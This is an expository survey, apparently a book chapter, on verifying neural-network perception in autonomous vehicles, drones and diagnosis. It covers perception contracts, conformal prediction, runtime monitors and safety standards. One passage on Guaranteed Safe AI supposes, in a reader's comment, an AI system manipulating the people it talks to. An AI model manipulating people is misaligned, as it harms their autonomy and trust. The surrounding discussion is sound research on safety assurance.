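The camera is one metre above the road. Its offset from the centreline ranges from −40 to 40 units of roughly 5 centimetres each, or about two metres to either side, and its viewing angle ranges from −60° to 60°. Its images have 32 by 32 grey pixels. Yang and Rinard trained a small network on 130,000 such images and then divided S into 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. The verifier took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

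They proved that the network's estimate of the offset is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, and its estimate of the angle never by more than 7.13°. At this scale, 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, which is a large error in a lane 2.5 metres wide. But for 99% of the states, the proved limit on the offset error was below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres.

Most of the large limits reflect large errors. When Yang and Rinard sampled positions within the tiles, they found actual errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08°. The proof therefore also shows where the network is unreliable. An engineer could exclude those positions from S, or train the network further and run Tiler again.

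### What the theorem assumes

Premise 5 is false in its strict form. This theorem is about camera positions, and the correct answers come from geometry, not from an annotator. It establishes correctness about the world as defined by the condition d(f(x), λ(s)) ≤ ε, where ε is 12.66 units for the offset.

However, Yang and Rinard invented this world. The road is perfectly flat, the lines have exact widths and brightnesses, and the camera's height never changes. Anyone using the network in a real car would have to assume that each real image falls inside the box for the tile the car is in. Rain, a dirty lens, a shadow or another car could make that assumption false, and all of them lie outside S. This is the gap between model and world that Brian Cantwell Smith described for conventional programs.

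One could add some of these things to S, but each new dimension multiplies the number of tiles. Dividing the camera's height into 100 steps would give 96 million tiles, which would take about two months to check at the same speed. Adding 100 levels of daylight would increase that to 17 years. A faster computer would shorten the check, but it wouldn't help with conditions that nobody has a formula for. Geometry determines how a painted line looks from a new angle, but no one can list all the ways mud might cover a lens. Yang and Rinard expect the technique to suit problems with few dimensions and an observation process that people can model precisely.

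Such problems also need learning least, because engineers who know g completely can have a computer draw the road from many positions and report the position whose drawing best matches the camera's image.

The car can sometimes detect that the theorem doesn't apply. Yang and Rinard know of no efficient way to decide whether their modelled camera could have produced a given image, but a program can check whether the image lies in any of the boxes. If it lies in none, the model doesn't describe the scene. If it lies in one, the theorem may still not apply, because dirt on the lens could turn the image from one position into one that fits the box for another.

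### Signs, runways and real cameras

Later researchers have moved this approach closer to real pictures. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry estimate a camera's position relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. From the object's outline and the camera's properties, they derive a function that draws the object as it appears from any position. They then train a network to recover the position from the image, with a guaranteed limit on its error.

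The guarantee holds only if the whole sign is in view, the camera stays within a stated range of positions, and the real black-and-white image differs from the drawn one by a limited amount of pixel noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues also exclude orientations in which a symmetrical sign looks the same from two widely separated positions, since no function of the image could tell them apart. They tried the network on images of a traffic sign from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness, and its estimates agreed with the guaranteed limit. This is evidence that the noise condition can hold for a real sensor. But the condition presumably compares the image with one drawn from the camera's true position, and a moving car could not check this directly because it has no access to that position.

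Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from an actual photograph and work out how its pixels would change if the camera moved or turned. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by an angle ψ, the central pixel shows what was previously 1,000 × tan ψ pixels to the side. For one degree, that is about 17 pixels. To limit a pixel's brightness over a range of angles, they sample some angles and use the fastest rate at which the brightness can change. Suppose it is 100 at one angle and 104 at another 0.1° away, and can't change by more than 200 per degree. Then it can be at most

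(100 + 104)/2 + (200 × 0.1)/2 = 112

anywhere between them. A verifier uses such limits to check that the network's answer stays the same for the whole range of angles.

This is a robustness proof, but the label extends to the other images because they show the same scene, which is a better reason than closeness in pixel values. A stop sign is still a stop sign when the camera turns. Durand and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in networks from the verification competition and in a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible.

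For a camera that changes position, the calculation assumes that the object is flat and that nothing comes between it and the camera. It also assumes that the lens distortion is known. When the camera turns, its view includes parts of the scene that the photograph didn't record, and the method has to fill them with black or some other padding. Each proof covers only one photograph, so it applies to that sign in that day's weather.

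Most work on verifying vision-based control concerns runways and lanes. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), few studies handle camera images directly. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that limits derived from geometry work well in structured settings like these but work poorly elsewhere. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a runway-landing method that derives exact constraints on the image from a range of camera positions, but only for simple image transformations. Airports paint markings of known shape and keep other objects off the runway, so the world fits the model partly because people maintain it that way, which is much less true of city streets.

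### The embedding gap

A safety engineer states requirements about roads and cars, while a verifier checks properties of vectors. This mismatch is called the *embedding gap*. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term a little more narrowly, for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network with proofs about the program around it. Cordeiro and colleagues give a minimal example in which a program encodes "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1. Verifiers usually check the whole range from 0 to 1, so a proof can fail because of an input such as 0.97, which means nothing to the user.

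Vehicle is a language for writing a network's requirement once, in meaningful units. Its compiler translates the requirement for the training program, for the verifier, and for a proof assistant that checks the argument about the rest of the system. The complete proof has three lemmas:

1. If the controller has property Φ, the system has the safety property Ψ.
2. If the network has property Ξ, then the network together with the code that converts its inputs and outputs has property Φ.
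3. The trained network has property Ξ.

Daggitt and colleagues apply this to a simulated car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 metre per time step and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Φ is the requirement

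|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25.

The first lemma comes down to simple arithmetic. Let p be the car's current distance from the centre of the road and q its previous one. If nothing changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last and reach p + (p − q). With a correction c and a wind shift w, it reaches 2p − q + c + w instead. The sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 each time, so 2p − q differs from 2x − y by at most 0.75. The car therefore ends up less than

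1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres

from the centre, which keeps it on the road.

For the second lemma, the code converts each reading r into (r + 4)/8, so that the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. If a and b are the converted readings, Φ becomes the property Ξ, that |c + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25 whenever a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Few engineers would recognise Ξ as a rule about staying on a road, so it helps that a compiler can produce it. A verifier proves the third lemma.

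Vehicle thus closes the gap between metres and vectors, but it still assumes that the sensor's reading is within 0.25 metres of the car's true position on the road. If the sensor were wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the sum would be 3.75, and the car might leave the road even though all three lemmas were still true. An engineer can test a simple position sensor with a tape measure. But if a camera and a second network supplied the position, the 0.25-metre limit would be a claim about that network's correctness. Researchers call such a limit on perception error a perception contract. Yang and Rinard's network would meet it for at least 99% of their states, but not everywhere, since its proved limit is 63 centimetres.

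### Regions of sentences

The gap is different for text. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues consider a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, as several proposed laws would require. An encoder turns each message into a vector, and a classifier predicts from the vector whether the message asks this question. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same output for every vector in some region around the original message's vector.

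Any vector near a photograph's vector is also an image, though perhaps an odd one, but most vectors near a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence. A small region around a sentence's vector is easier to verify, but it may contain no other sentence. Enlarging the region takes in more sentences, but the verifier then succeeds less often. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments with regions defined purely by distance.

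A region can also contain the wrong sentences. One of their examples starts from the message "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model they used to reword it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the encoder places this sentence in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. The consequences could be worse with medical advice. "You can take these with alcohol" and "You can't take these with alcohol" differ by one word, and an encoder that mostly reflects the topic might place them close together.

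Casadio and colleagues reduce the problem by making each region a box around the vectors of a sentence and several rewordings of it, rotated to fit them closely. Verifiers could prove more of these regions, which also contained more new rewordings. The researchers recommend reporting how often a verified region includes sentences of the wrong class. But someone has to judge which rewordings keep the meaning, and can judge only a sample. The proof covers only the step from the vector to the answer, so the step from the sentence to the vector still depends on testing.

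### Learned descriptions of the input

If nobody can write down which images a street can produce, one might train a model to describe them. A generative model turns lists of random numbers into realistic images. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a type called a flow, which is reversible, so that each image corresponds to exactly one list z. They designed it so that the most typical images, up to any chosen share of the probability, are those with

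|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| ≤ r.

If z is a single number and the distribution they favour is in its standard form, r = 4.6 would include 99% of the probability. The condition suits verifiers because it consists of linear constraints. The verifier can then check a claim for every image the flow produces from such a list, and ignore all other arrays of pixels.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested the claim that a classifier of handwritten digits is always confident when it answers 0 or 9. Without the flow, the verifier found counterexamples that were meaningless noise, but with the flow it found them among typical inputs, which are more useful for understanding how the classifier would fail in use.

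This makes the method a good way to look for faults, but a guarantee based on it would be weaker than it sounds. The 99% is a probability under the flow, which may assign snowy images such a low probability that the verifier never checks them. Even if the flow's probabilities were accurate, leaving out atypical images would be risky, because some of them show pedestrians, such as a person in a wheelchair at dusk.

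Other researchers use a generative model as a stand-in for the camera. It produces an image from the state, such as a car's position, and some extra numbers that represent everything else affecting the picture. Connecting this model to the controller gives one network with relatively few inputs, which is much easier to verify than one that takes thousands of pixels as input. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this approach. Its procedure divides the possible starting states into cells and simulates many trajectories from each cell to look for failures. It also tries to prove cells safe by computing limits on where the vehicle can go.

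Such a proof applies to the real system only if, for each image the real camera would produce, the stand-in can produce the same image or one that has the same effect on the controller. Proving that would require a description of the real camera's images, which is what the generative model was supposed to supply. A further model could judge whether the first one is realistic, but it would need the same justification. Xie and colleagues' specification network leads to the same regress because it defines a stop sign by what another network recognises.

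The regress can end if somebody derives the description from physics, as Yang and Rinard did from known geometry, or if engineers test it by comparing the generated images with a large sample of real ones. Testing the generative model has the same limits as testing the detector, but it may still help, since one well-tested generative model could support proofs about many controllers.

### Settling for a probability

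Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, draw a general conclusion from such difficulties. They call deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice, because the environment is too uncertain, and aim for statements of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

They also doubt that a network alone can achieve a useful ε, because its failures are too easy to find. They propose running it with a monitor. The monitor uses recorded examples, grouped by the features the network computes from them. It encloses each group in a box and marks the box good or bad according to whether the network's answers there were right. It then accepts the network's answer to a new input if the input's features fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one. A monitor that rejected every answer would make the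 network safe but useless, so the guarantee also has to cover how often the monitor can give a confident verdict.

Suppose a good box contains 1,000 independent examples that nobody used to draw it, and the network was right about all of them. By the rule of 3/n, the network's error rate in that box is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A separate limit for each box is better than one overall average. But each limit still assumes that future inputs resemble the recorded ones, and Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the limits into a single guarantee to future work.

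Their claim of infeasibility is too strong for a painted road with an idealised camera, but it seems right for open environments such as city traffic, which are their main concern.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is more ambitious. It aims for high-assurance, quantitative guarantees for AI systems in general, including highly autonomous ones. The approach has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the world model would be part of W and the safety specification would be R.

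Sanjit Seshia, who argued in 2016 that nobody could specify a stop sign in pixels, co-authored the proposal. The two positions are compatible because the proposal's requirements are about the world rather than pixels, but this makes any proof depend entirely on the world model.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the world. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules for deriving the effects of a system's actions, and even complete rules would be of little use without precise measurements of the starting conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biological knowledge that one kind of proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

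One reply is that the proposal doesn't demand certainty. Agustin Martinez Suñe, answering the critic Andrew Dickson, points out that the safety specification may itself involve probabilities of harm, so that nobody has to prove a failure rate of zero. This corrects a misreading, but the probabilities still come from the world model, which may be wrong:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

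If a proof gives one in a billion for the first term, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model leaves out something important, the total is about one in 1,000. The real risk may be lower, since not every omission causes harm, but the proof can't show that it is. Reducing the second term to one in a billion would take evidence that testing can't supply.

The other reply is that a world model needn't be accurate if it errs on the side of caution. A *sound overapproximation* includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't, as Tiler's boxes do. For example, a car's world model could allow every pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. This model requires no knowledge of what pedestrians intend, and it is sound as long as nobody runs faster. But it allows everyone on the pavement to dash in front of the car, so a car that had to be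 safe under it could hardly drive past them.

Readers debated such approximations in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal. One commenter asked how to construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a proof would need if an AI system might manipulate the people it talks to. This is hard because, while running speed has a physical limit, nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a person can come to believe. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would probably rule out any conversation.

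Another commenter dismissed useful overapproximations as "risible" and added that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second point seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can check for signs that the model has failed, such as an image outside all of Tiler's boxes. A further comment defended a smaller part of the plan, using AI to improve software security. The necessary world model is more manageable there, because people designed computers to follow rules. A proof about a server depends on the assumption that its memory chips keep the values the processor stores in them, which engineers can test far more easily than an assumption about what people will believe.

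## Whether a system can be verified around an imperfect learned component

An emergency braking system can keep a car from hitting people even if it misjudges how far away they are, as long as the error stays within a known limit. Many researchers therefore assume a limit on the learned mapping's errors, prove that the rest of the system is safe under that limit, and then look for evidence that the limit holds. They don't have to show that the mapping itself is correct or describe every image a street can produce.

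### Braking with a two-metre error

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. A learned module estimates the distance to a person standing in the road and is never wrong by more than 2 metres. The car is safe if it brakes fully when the estimate falls to 24.5 metres and keeps braking until it stops. By the time the true distance is 22.5 metres, the estimate is at most 24.5, so the car is already braking.

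Delays only raise the threshold. If the module makes ten estimates a second, the car can travel 1.5 metres between them, and a half-second delay in the brakes adds another 7.5 metres. The car should then brake when the estimate falls to 33.5 metres.

The proof is conventional and doesn't involve pixels. It also shows that the car can be safe despite many errors. An underestimate only makes the car brake early, so safety requires a limit only on overestimates. Even an overestimate does no harm while the person is 100 metres away. But a looser limit makes the car less useful. If estimates could be wrong by 20 metres in either direction, the car would have to brake at an estimate of 42.5 metres, and might brake for someone 62.5 metres away.

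If the module fails to detect the person, it gives no estimate, which violates the limit however accurate its other estimates are. This may be the more serious problem in practice, because detectors often miss pedestrians.

A *perception contract* generalises the two-metre limit. For each state of the world s, it gives a set M(s) of reports that the perception module may make in that state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states, and let f and g be the learned function and the observation process, as before. The conditions are:

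- Conformance: for every s in R and every x in g(s), the report f(x) is in M(s).
- Correctness: if the system is in a state s in R and its controller acts on any report in M(s), the next state is also in R.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in R stays there. Correctness is a matter for ordinary proof because it concerns the controller and the car's physics. Conformance is an empirical claim about the network and the world, so it belongs in W, the domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's formula.

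If M(s) consists of all the answers within ε of the ground truth, conformance means correctness about the world for the states in R. A contract can also allow larger errors where they do no harm. This is the main advantage of the approach, because the engineers can work out from the brakes and the speed which errors matter.

### Contracts built from data

One way to find a contract is to start from the control system. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) first uses standard methods to prove that an ideal version of the system, which receives the true values, stays within a set of safe states. It then looks for sets of reports M(s) that preserve this result. M(s) has to be large enough to include the network's actual reports but small enough that the system can still be proved safe. There may be no M(s) that meets both conditions, and then the engineers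 have to improve the network or change the controller.

Researchers have used contracts for lane keeping and for drones flying in formation, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to camera-based automatic landing. According to Miao and colleagues, the lane-keeping researchers used program analysis to establish the correctness condition but checked conformance only against recorded data.

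A controller knows the report but not the state, so it also has to use the contract in reverse. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learn an "inverse" contract from data. For each report, it gives a set that should contain the true state with high probability. A quadcopter whose controller used these sets landed safely on its pad, while a baseline controller without them failed.

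Miao and colleagues apply the idea to a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. One network detects the other car and another detects the lane. The researchers drove for three simulated hours in 20 kinds of weather and collected 5,000 pairs of true states and the networks' reports. From these they trained a third network, which returns a range of possible states for each report. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest state in that range, such as the one closest to the car ahead. The researchers prove that the car stays safe if the range always includes the true state and they have ranked the risks correctly.

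The experiment covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the controllers received the true values, the car was safe in all 54. When they received the networks' outputs instead, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe, and on average the car took only 2.8% longer to finish them. In the remaining 12, the logs showed that the true state was sometimes outside the range, so the theorem did not apply.

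On new data, the range included the true state 91.2% of the time, whereas the theorem requires this at every step. If the misses were independent, about one 100-step run in 10,000 would meet the requirement. The car succeeded much more often than that, presumably because misses cluster and most of them don't cause a crash. At least some of the 33 successes are therefore probably ordinary test results that the theorem does not explain.

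Nine of the 12 failures involved one of the three steering controllers, and another had none, although all three used the same networks in the same weather. This is probably because the controller influences the car's state, such as its distance from the centre of the lane. Evidence that a network meets its contract when used with one controller may therefore not apply when it is used with another.

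### Conformal prediction

A team that wants to derive an error limit from data, with a stated guarantee, can use *conformal prediction*. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain the basic method. Engineers measure the module's error on N cases for which they know the truth, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new case with probability 1 − α, they use as their limit the error in position

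k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 errors and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th recorded error. This is true even if the errors aren't normally distributed, and proving it requires no knowledge of how the network works.

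The guarantee is an average over new cases, so the 5% of cases outside the limit may all occur at dusk. A very small α also requires a lot of data. If k is larger than N, no recorded error can serve as the limit, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. A limit that fails once in a billion cases would need about a billion recorded errors, which is the same kind of requirement as the zero-failure bound for tests.

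The condition that the next error comes from the same source is called *exchangeability*. Strictly, it means every order of the N + 1 errors is equally likely. If engineers record the errors in summer and the car then drives in snow, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives the absence of such a shift as an example of an assumption that connects a proof to the real system. It draws 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring. Those papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

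Successive images from one drive also violate exchangeability, because their errors tend to be alike. Engineers can treat each whole drive as one case, but they then need a limit that holds at every step. They can simply divide α equally among the steps. For a drive of 90 steps and an overall guarantee of 95%, each step gets an α of about 0.056%. The team then needs at least 1,799 recorded drives to get any limit, and the limit will usually be loose.

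Geng and colleagues instead divide α among regions of the state space, since a network's errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. For each region, they take the largest error that each run produced there and apply conformal prediction to these values to set an error limit. A program then calculates sets containing every state the vehicle could reach if the network's errors stay within these limits. The whole run stays within these sets with a probability of at least 95%.

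They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which an underpowered car has to build up speed on one hill to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the calculated sets were about 21% narrower in total than those of the best time-based method. The limits held throughout 95.2% of the test runs, compared with 94.2% for the time-based method. But the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two or three regions the sets were wider than the time-based ones.

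Geng and colleagues call the blur a distribution shift because they trained the network on sharp images, but they set the limits using runs with the same blur as the test runs. Conformal prediction can thus give valid limits for a network outside its training conditions if somebody has measured its errors in the new conditions, so it does not protect against unexpected blur.

### Checking the limit in a new place

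Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the move to new conditions directly, in three steps:

1. They divide the states into tiles and use recorded data to estimate how often each size of error occurs in each tile. Each estimate is a range, such as 10% to 20%, wide enough to give a chosen level of confidence.
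2. A program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of success that is consistent with those ranges.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates also fall within the ranges.

This gives a guarantee with two probabilities. With probability 1 − γ, the old analysis applies in the new environment, and if it applies, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges are more likely to fit a new environment, but they also include worse error rates, which lowers the probability of success that the model checker can guarantee.

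In Peper and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated agent crosses a 12-by-12-unit square towards a target whose position it estimates with random errors. From the far corner, its guaranteed probability of success was only 69%, although its measured success rate was 100% in tests under the original conditions. When the researchers shifted the position estimates by 2.45 units or more, the success rate fell to about 50% or lower, and the calculated probability that the old analysis still applied fell to zero, compared with 65–78% without a shift. They left out smaller shifts because they could not determine conclusively whether the old analysis should still apply. An engineer would probably most want help with those smaller shifts, since a success rate of 50% is easy to notice without a model checker.

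Peper and colleagues also analysed Mountain Car with noisy images and obtained a guaranteed success probability of 99.91% from certain starting points. In one of these, the car is at top speed and about four steps from the goal. They name the size of the models as the main limitation. Their figure for the new environment is the median over all tiles, so the fit of the old analysis may be worse than this figure on up to half of the tiles.

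### Proofs, tests and assumptions together

Most real systems combine components that can be proved correct in some respects with others that can only be tested. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines both kinds of evidence and calculates what they establish about the whole system. A user can prove each component's contract with a machine-checked proof, test it in simulation, or assume it holds with a stated probability. If one contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, the tool concludes that both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound is valid even if their failures are related.

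Their main example is a car with emergency braking and three distance sensors. The radar's makers guarantee its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's makers guarantee its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned model, which has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 2 metres of the truth, so is the median, whatever the camera's reading is, because the median is always either one of their two readings or a value between them.

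The conditions for both guarantees held in 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues needed to test the perception system only in the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, they could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time without the proofs gave a lower bound of 91.55%. In a second example, a drone that had to stay clear of a wall and the floor, the lower bounds were 99.81% with the proofs and 99.61% without them.

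The gain is real, but 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in one case in 18. The probabilities also apply only to the simulator, and in the car example Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The simulated camera contains no neural network and reports the true distance with a small random error, so the example shows how to combine the evidence but not how a real learned component would affect the result.

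AI can make the proofs faster to write. The researchers spent significant time writing the proofs for the car by hand, while the coding assistant Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the assistant to get the proofs right, because a separate program checks each one.

### Redundancy and shared causes

The median protects the car from one bad sensor. Redundancy can turn several mediocre components into one very reliable system, as engineers often hope, only if the components rarely fail together. Suppose three channels each miss a person once in 1,000 cases, and the car brakes if any of them detects someone. All three miss the person once in a billion cases if their misses are independent, but once in 1,000 if every miss has the same cause, such as a dark coat at dusk.

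If only 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three, the car misses a person about once in 100,000 cases, 10,000 times as often as if the channels failed independently. To claim a rate of one in a billion, an engineer would have to show that shared causes account for no more than about one in a million of each channel's misses. Butler and Finelli's objection to testing for independence applies to showing this too.

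Redundancy also increases false alarms. If any channel can trigger the brakes, the car may brake unnecessarily up to three times as often as with one channel. A majority vote avoids most of these false alarms, but then two simultaneous misses are enough to cause a failure. Even if the channels fail independently, that happens about three times in a million.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail independently than three networks trained on the same photographs. A dark coat that hides a person from a camera may not affect a radar. But one set of conditions can still make them all fail, as happened at Warsaw with the A320's two ways of detecting the runway. In ScenicProver's example, a motorcycle ahead could be too narrow for the radar's guarantee to apply, and falling snow would void the laser's, leaving the camera as the only sensor likely to work.

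The simulation also favors the median, because the radar reads too high when it fails and the laser reads too low. If both fail badly at once, the median is the camera's reading, which is always nearly right. Real sensors could be wrong in the same direction.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A system can also tolerate errors by detecting them during operation. A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches the system and raises an alarm when something violates a rule. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a research workshop, describes monitors for a robotic arm that captures space debris. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a valid grasping point and avoiding collisions. When they introduced faults, the monitors detected them. Tests on a physical rig also revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

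A monitor that checks a written rule is ordinary software, and engineers can verify it as such. However, it can only apply the rule to the information it receives. The same report describes a monitor that checks the distance between a robot and a worker in a simulated warehouse. In a real warehouse, a sensor would first have to find the worker. If a learned detector did this, the monitor would raise no alarm about a worker the detector missed.

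Some monitors are themselves learned, including the network that Miao and colleagues use to estimate the range of possible states. Such a monitor can be useful, but its error rate needs the same kind of evidence as that of the component it monitors. Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90% of those misses in tests. The combination misses one person in 10,000, but only if the monitor catches the same share of misses in use. If both networks learned from the same pictures, the monitor may be weakest on the unfamiliar cases that the detector misses.

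An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safe in response. In the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. For the car at 15 m/s, the simple controller could be a rule that brakes fully, and it must take over while the car is at least 22.5 metres from the obstacle. ScenicProver's car has a similar component that overrides the normal throttle when the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues proved that this component always commands braking in that case.

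If the distance that triggers the fallback comes from a learned module, the car's safety still depends on a perception contract. But if it comes from a sensor whose errors engineers can limit by physical argument, no error in the learned module can defeat the emergency brake. The argument against verification then does not apply to this safety function, because the function's proof makes no assumption about the learned mapping. This is the best outcome the approach offers, but it is possible only when a simpler sensor can supply the information the safety function needs. A radar or laser can often detect a solid object ahead, but it can't easily determine whether a person on the pavement is about to step into the road. By the time that person is 10 metres in front of the car, full braking is too late.

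### When errors have no safe response

The braking example works because stopping is usually safe. But a sudden stop on a fast motorway may cause a collision from behind, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may leave the patient in danger. The workshop report describes a drone for inspecting mines, where GPS doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it is meant to retrace its path and land. It can hit a wall or a person on the way back, so the fallback may need reliable perception as much as the mission did.

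Diagnosis is different because the model's output is the product, and there may be no controller or brake to compensate for an error. Suppose a model reports "cancer", "no cancer" or "refer to a doctor". A contract that protects patients with cancer has to rule out "no cancer" for all of them. To meet it, the model must never miss a cancer, which is most of what we wanted to verify.

Conformal prediction with an average guarantee can still miss every cancer. If 10 patients in 1,000 have cancer, a model that reports "no cancer" for everyone is right 99% of the time, so it meets an average guarantee of 95% while missing all ten. A hospital could set a separate limit using only patients with cancer, much as Geng and colleagues set separate limits for each region. That would be a considerable improvement, but at the same 95% level the model could still miss one cancer in 20 on average, and the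 guarantee would depend on future patients resembling the recorded ones.

A clinician can sometimes take the place of the fallback controller. The workshop report describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that applies rules written by clinicians and suggests possible diagnoses, but leaves the final judgement to them. The same arrangement can make a learned model safer if the clinician examines the patient and has other evidence that might contradict the model. But if a hospital uses a model to decide which scans a doctor doesn't need to read, no doctor will look at the scans in which the model missed a tumour.

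## What standards, regulators and laws accept as evidence

Before a company can sell a model that sorts scans, or run a train that watches the track by itself, it usually has to convince an outside assessor that the system is safe enough. Assessors have to make these decisions while people still disagree about whether a learned mapping can be verified, so they need rules about which evidence is enough. They have had such rules for conventional software for decades.

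### Methods in place of a failure rate

IEC 61508 treats hardware and software differently. Hardware components wear out at random, so engineers can calculate how often they will fail and compare the result with the limit for the required safety integrity level (SIL). Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, and removing their causes requires changing the design, the procedures or something similar.

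For software, the standard therefore normally prescribes methods rather than a measured failure rate. It lists ways of specifying, designing, reviewing and testing programs, and recommends them more strongly as the level rises. From SIL 2 upwards it highly recommends tests that execute every statement, and from SIL 3, tests that take every branch. At SIL 4 it adds modified condition/decision coverage and formal proof. The reasoning is that developers who use these methods make fewer mistakes and find more of the ones they make. An assessor who accepts a program for a SIL 4 function usually does so because its developers used the right methods, without anyone having measured how often the program fails.

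### Why a trained network doesn't fit

A trained network can satisfy some of these recommendations without becoming any safer. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, which engineers can specify, review and test like any other code. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) points out that a single random input can execute most of this code. One photograph of an empty street could therefore give a pedestrian detector almost complete statement coverage, even if the detector has never processed an image of a pedestrian.

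Thomas and Conrad cite two further problems from an analysis of aviation software. Safety standards call for engineers to trace each part of a program to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can trace a weight to a requirement such as "detect people in wheelchairs". Reviewers are also supposed to check a program's detailed requirements for accuracy and consistency, which they can't do if those requirements exist only as weights. Tests on separate data can meet some, but not all, of the verification objectives.

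One partial remedy is to divide the operational domain into very small pieces, such as "one adult on a level crossing at dusk", each with its own requirement and tests. Thomas and Conrad think a component developed this way could reach the lowest grades of integrity, and perhaps slightly more. For higher grades, they rely on redundant channels and monitors in the surrounding system.

### Classes and usage levels

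In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It then sorts the parts of an AI system into three classes:

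- Class I: engineers can develop and review the part under existing standards. The software libraries that run a network belong here.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can find additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: nobody knows such methods.

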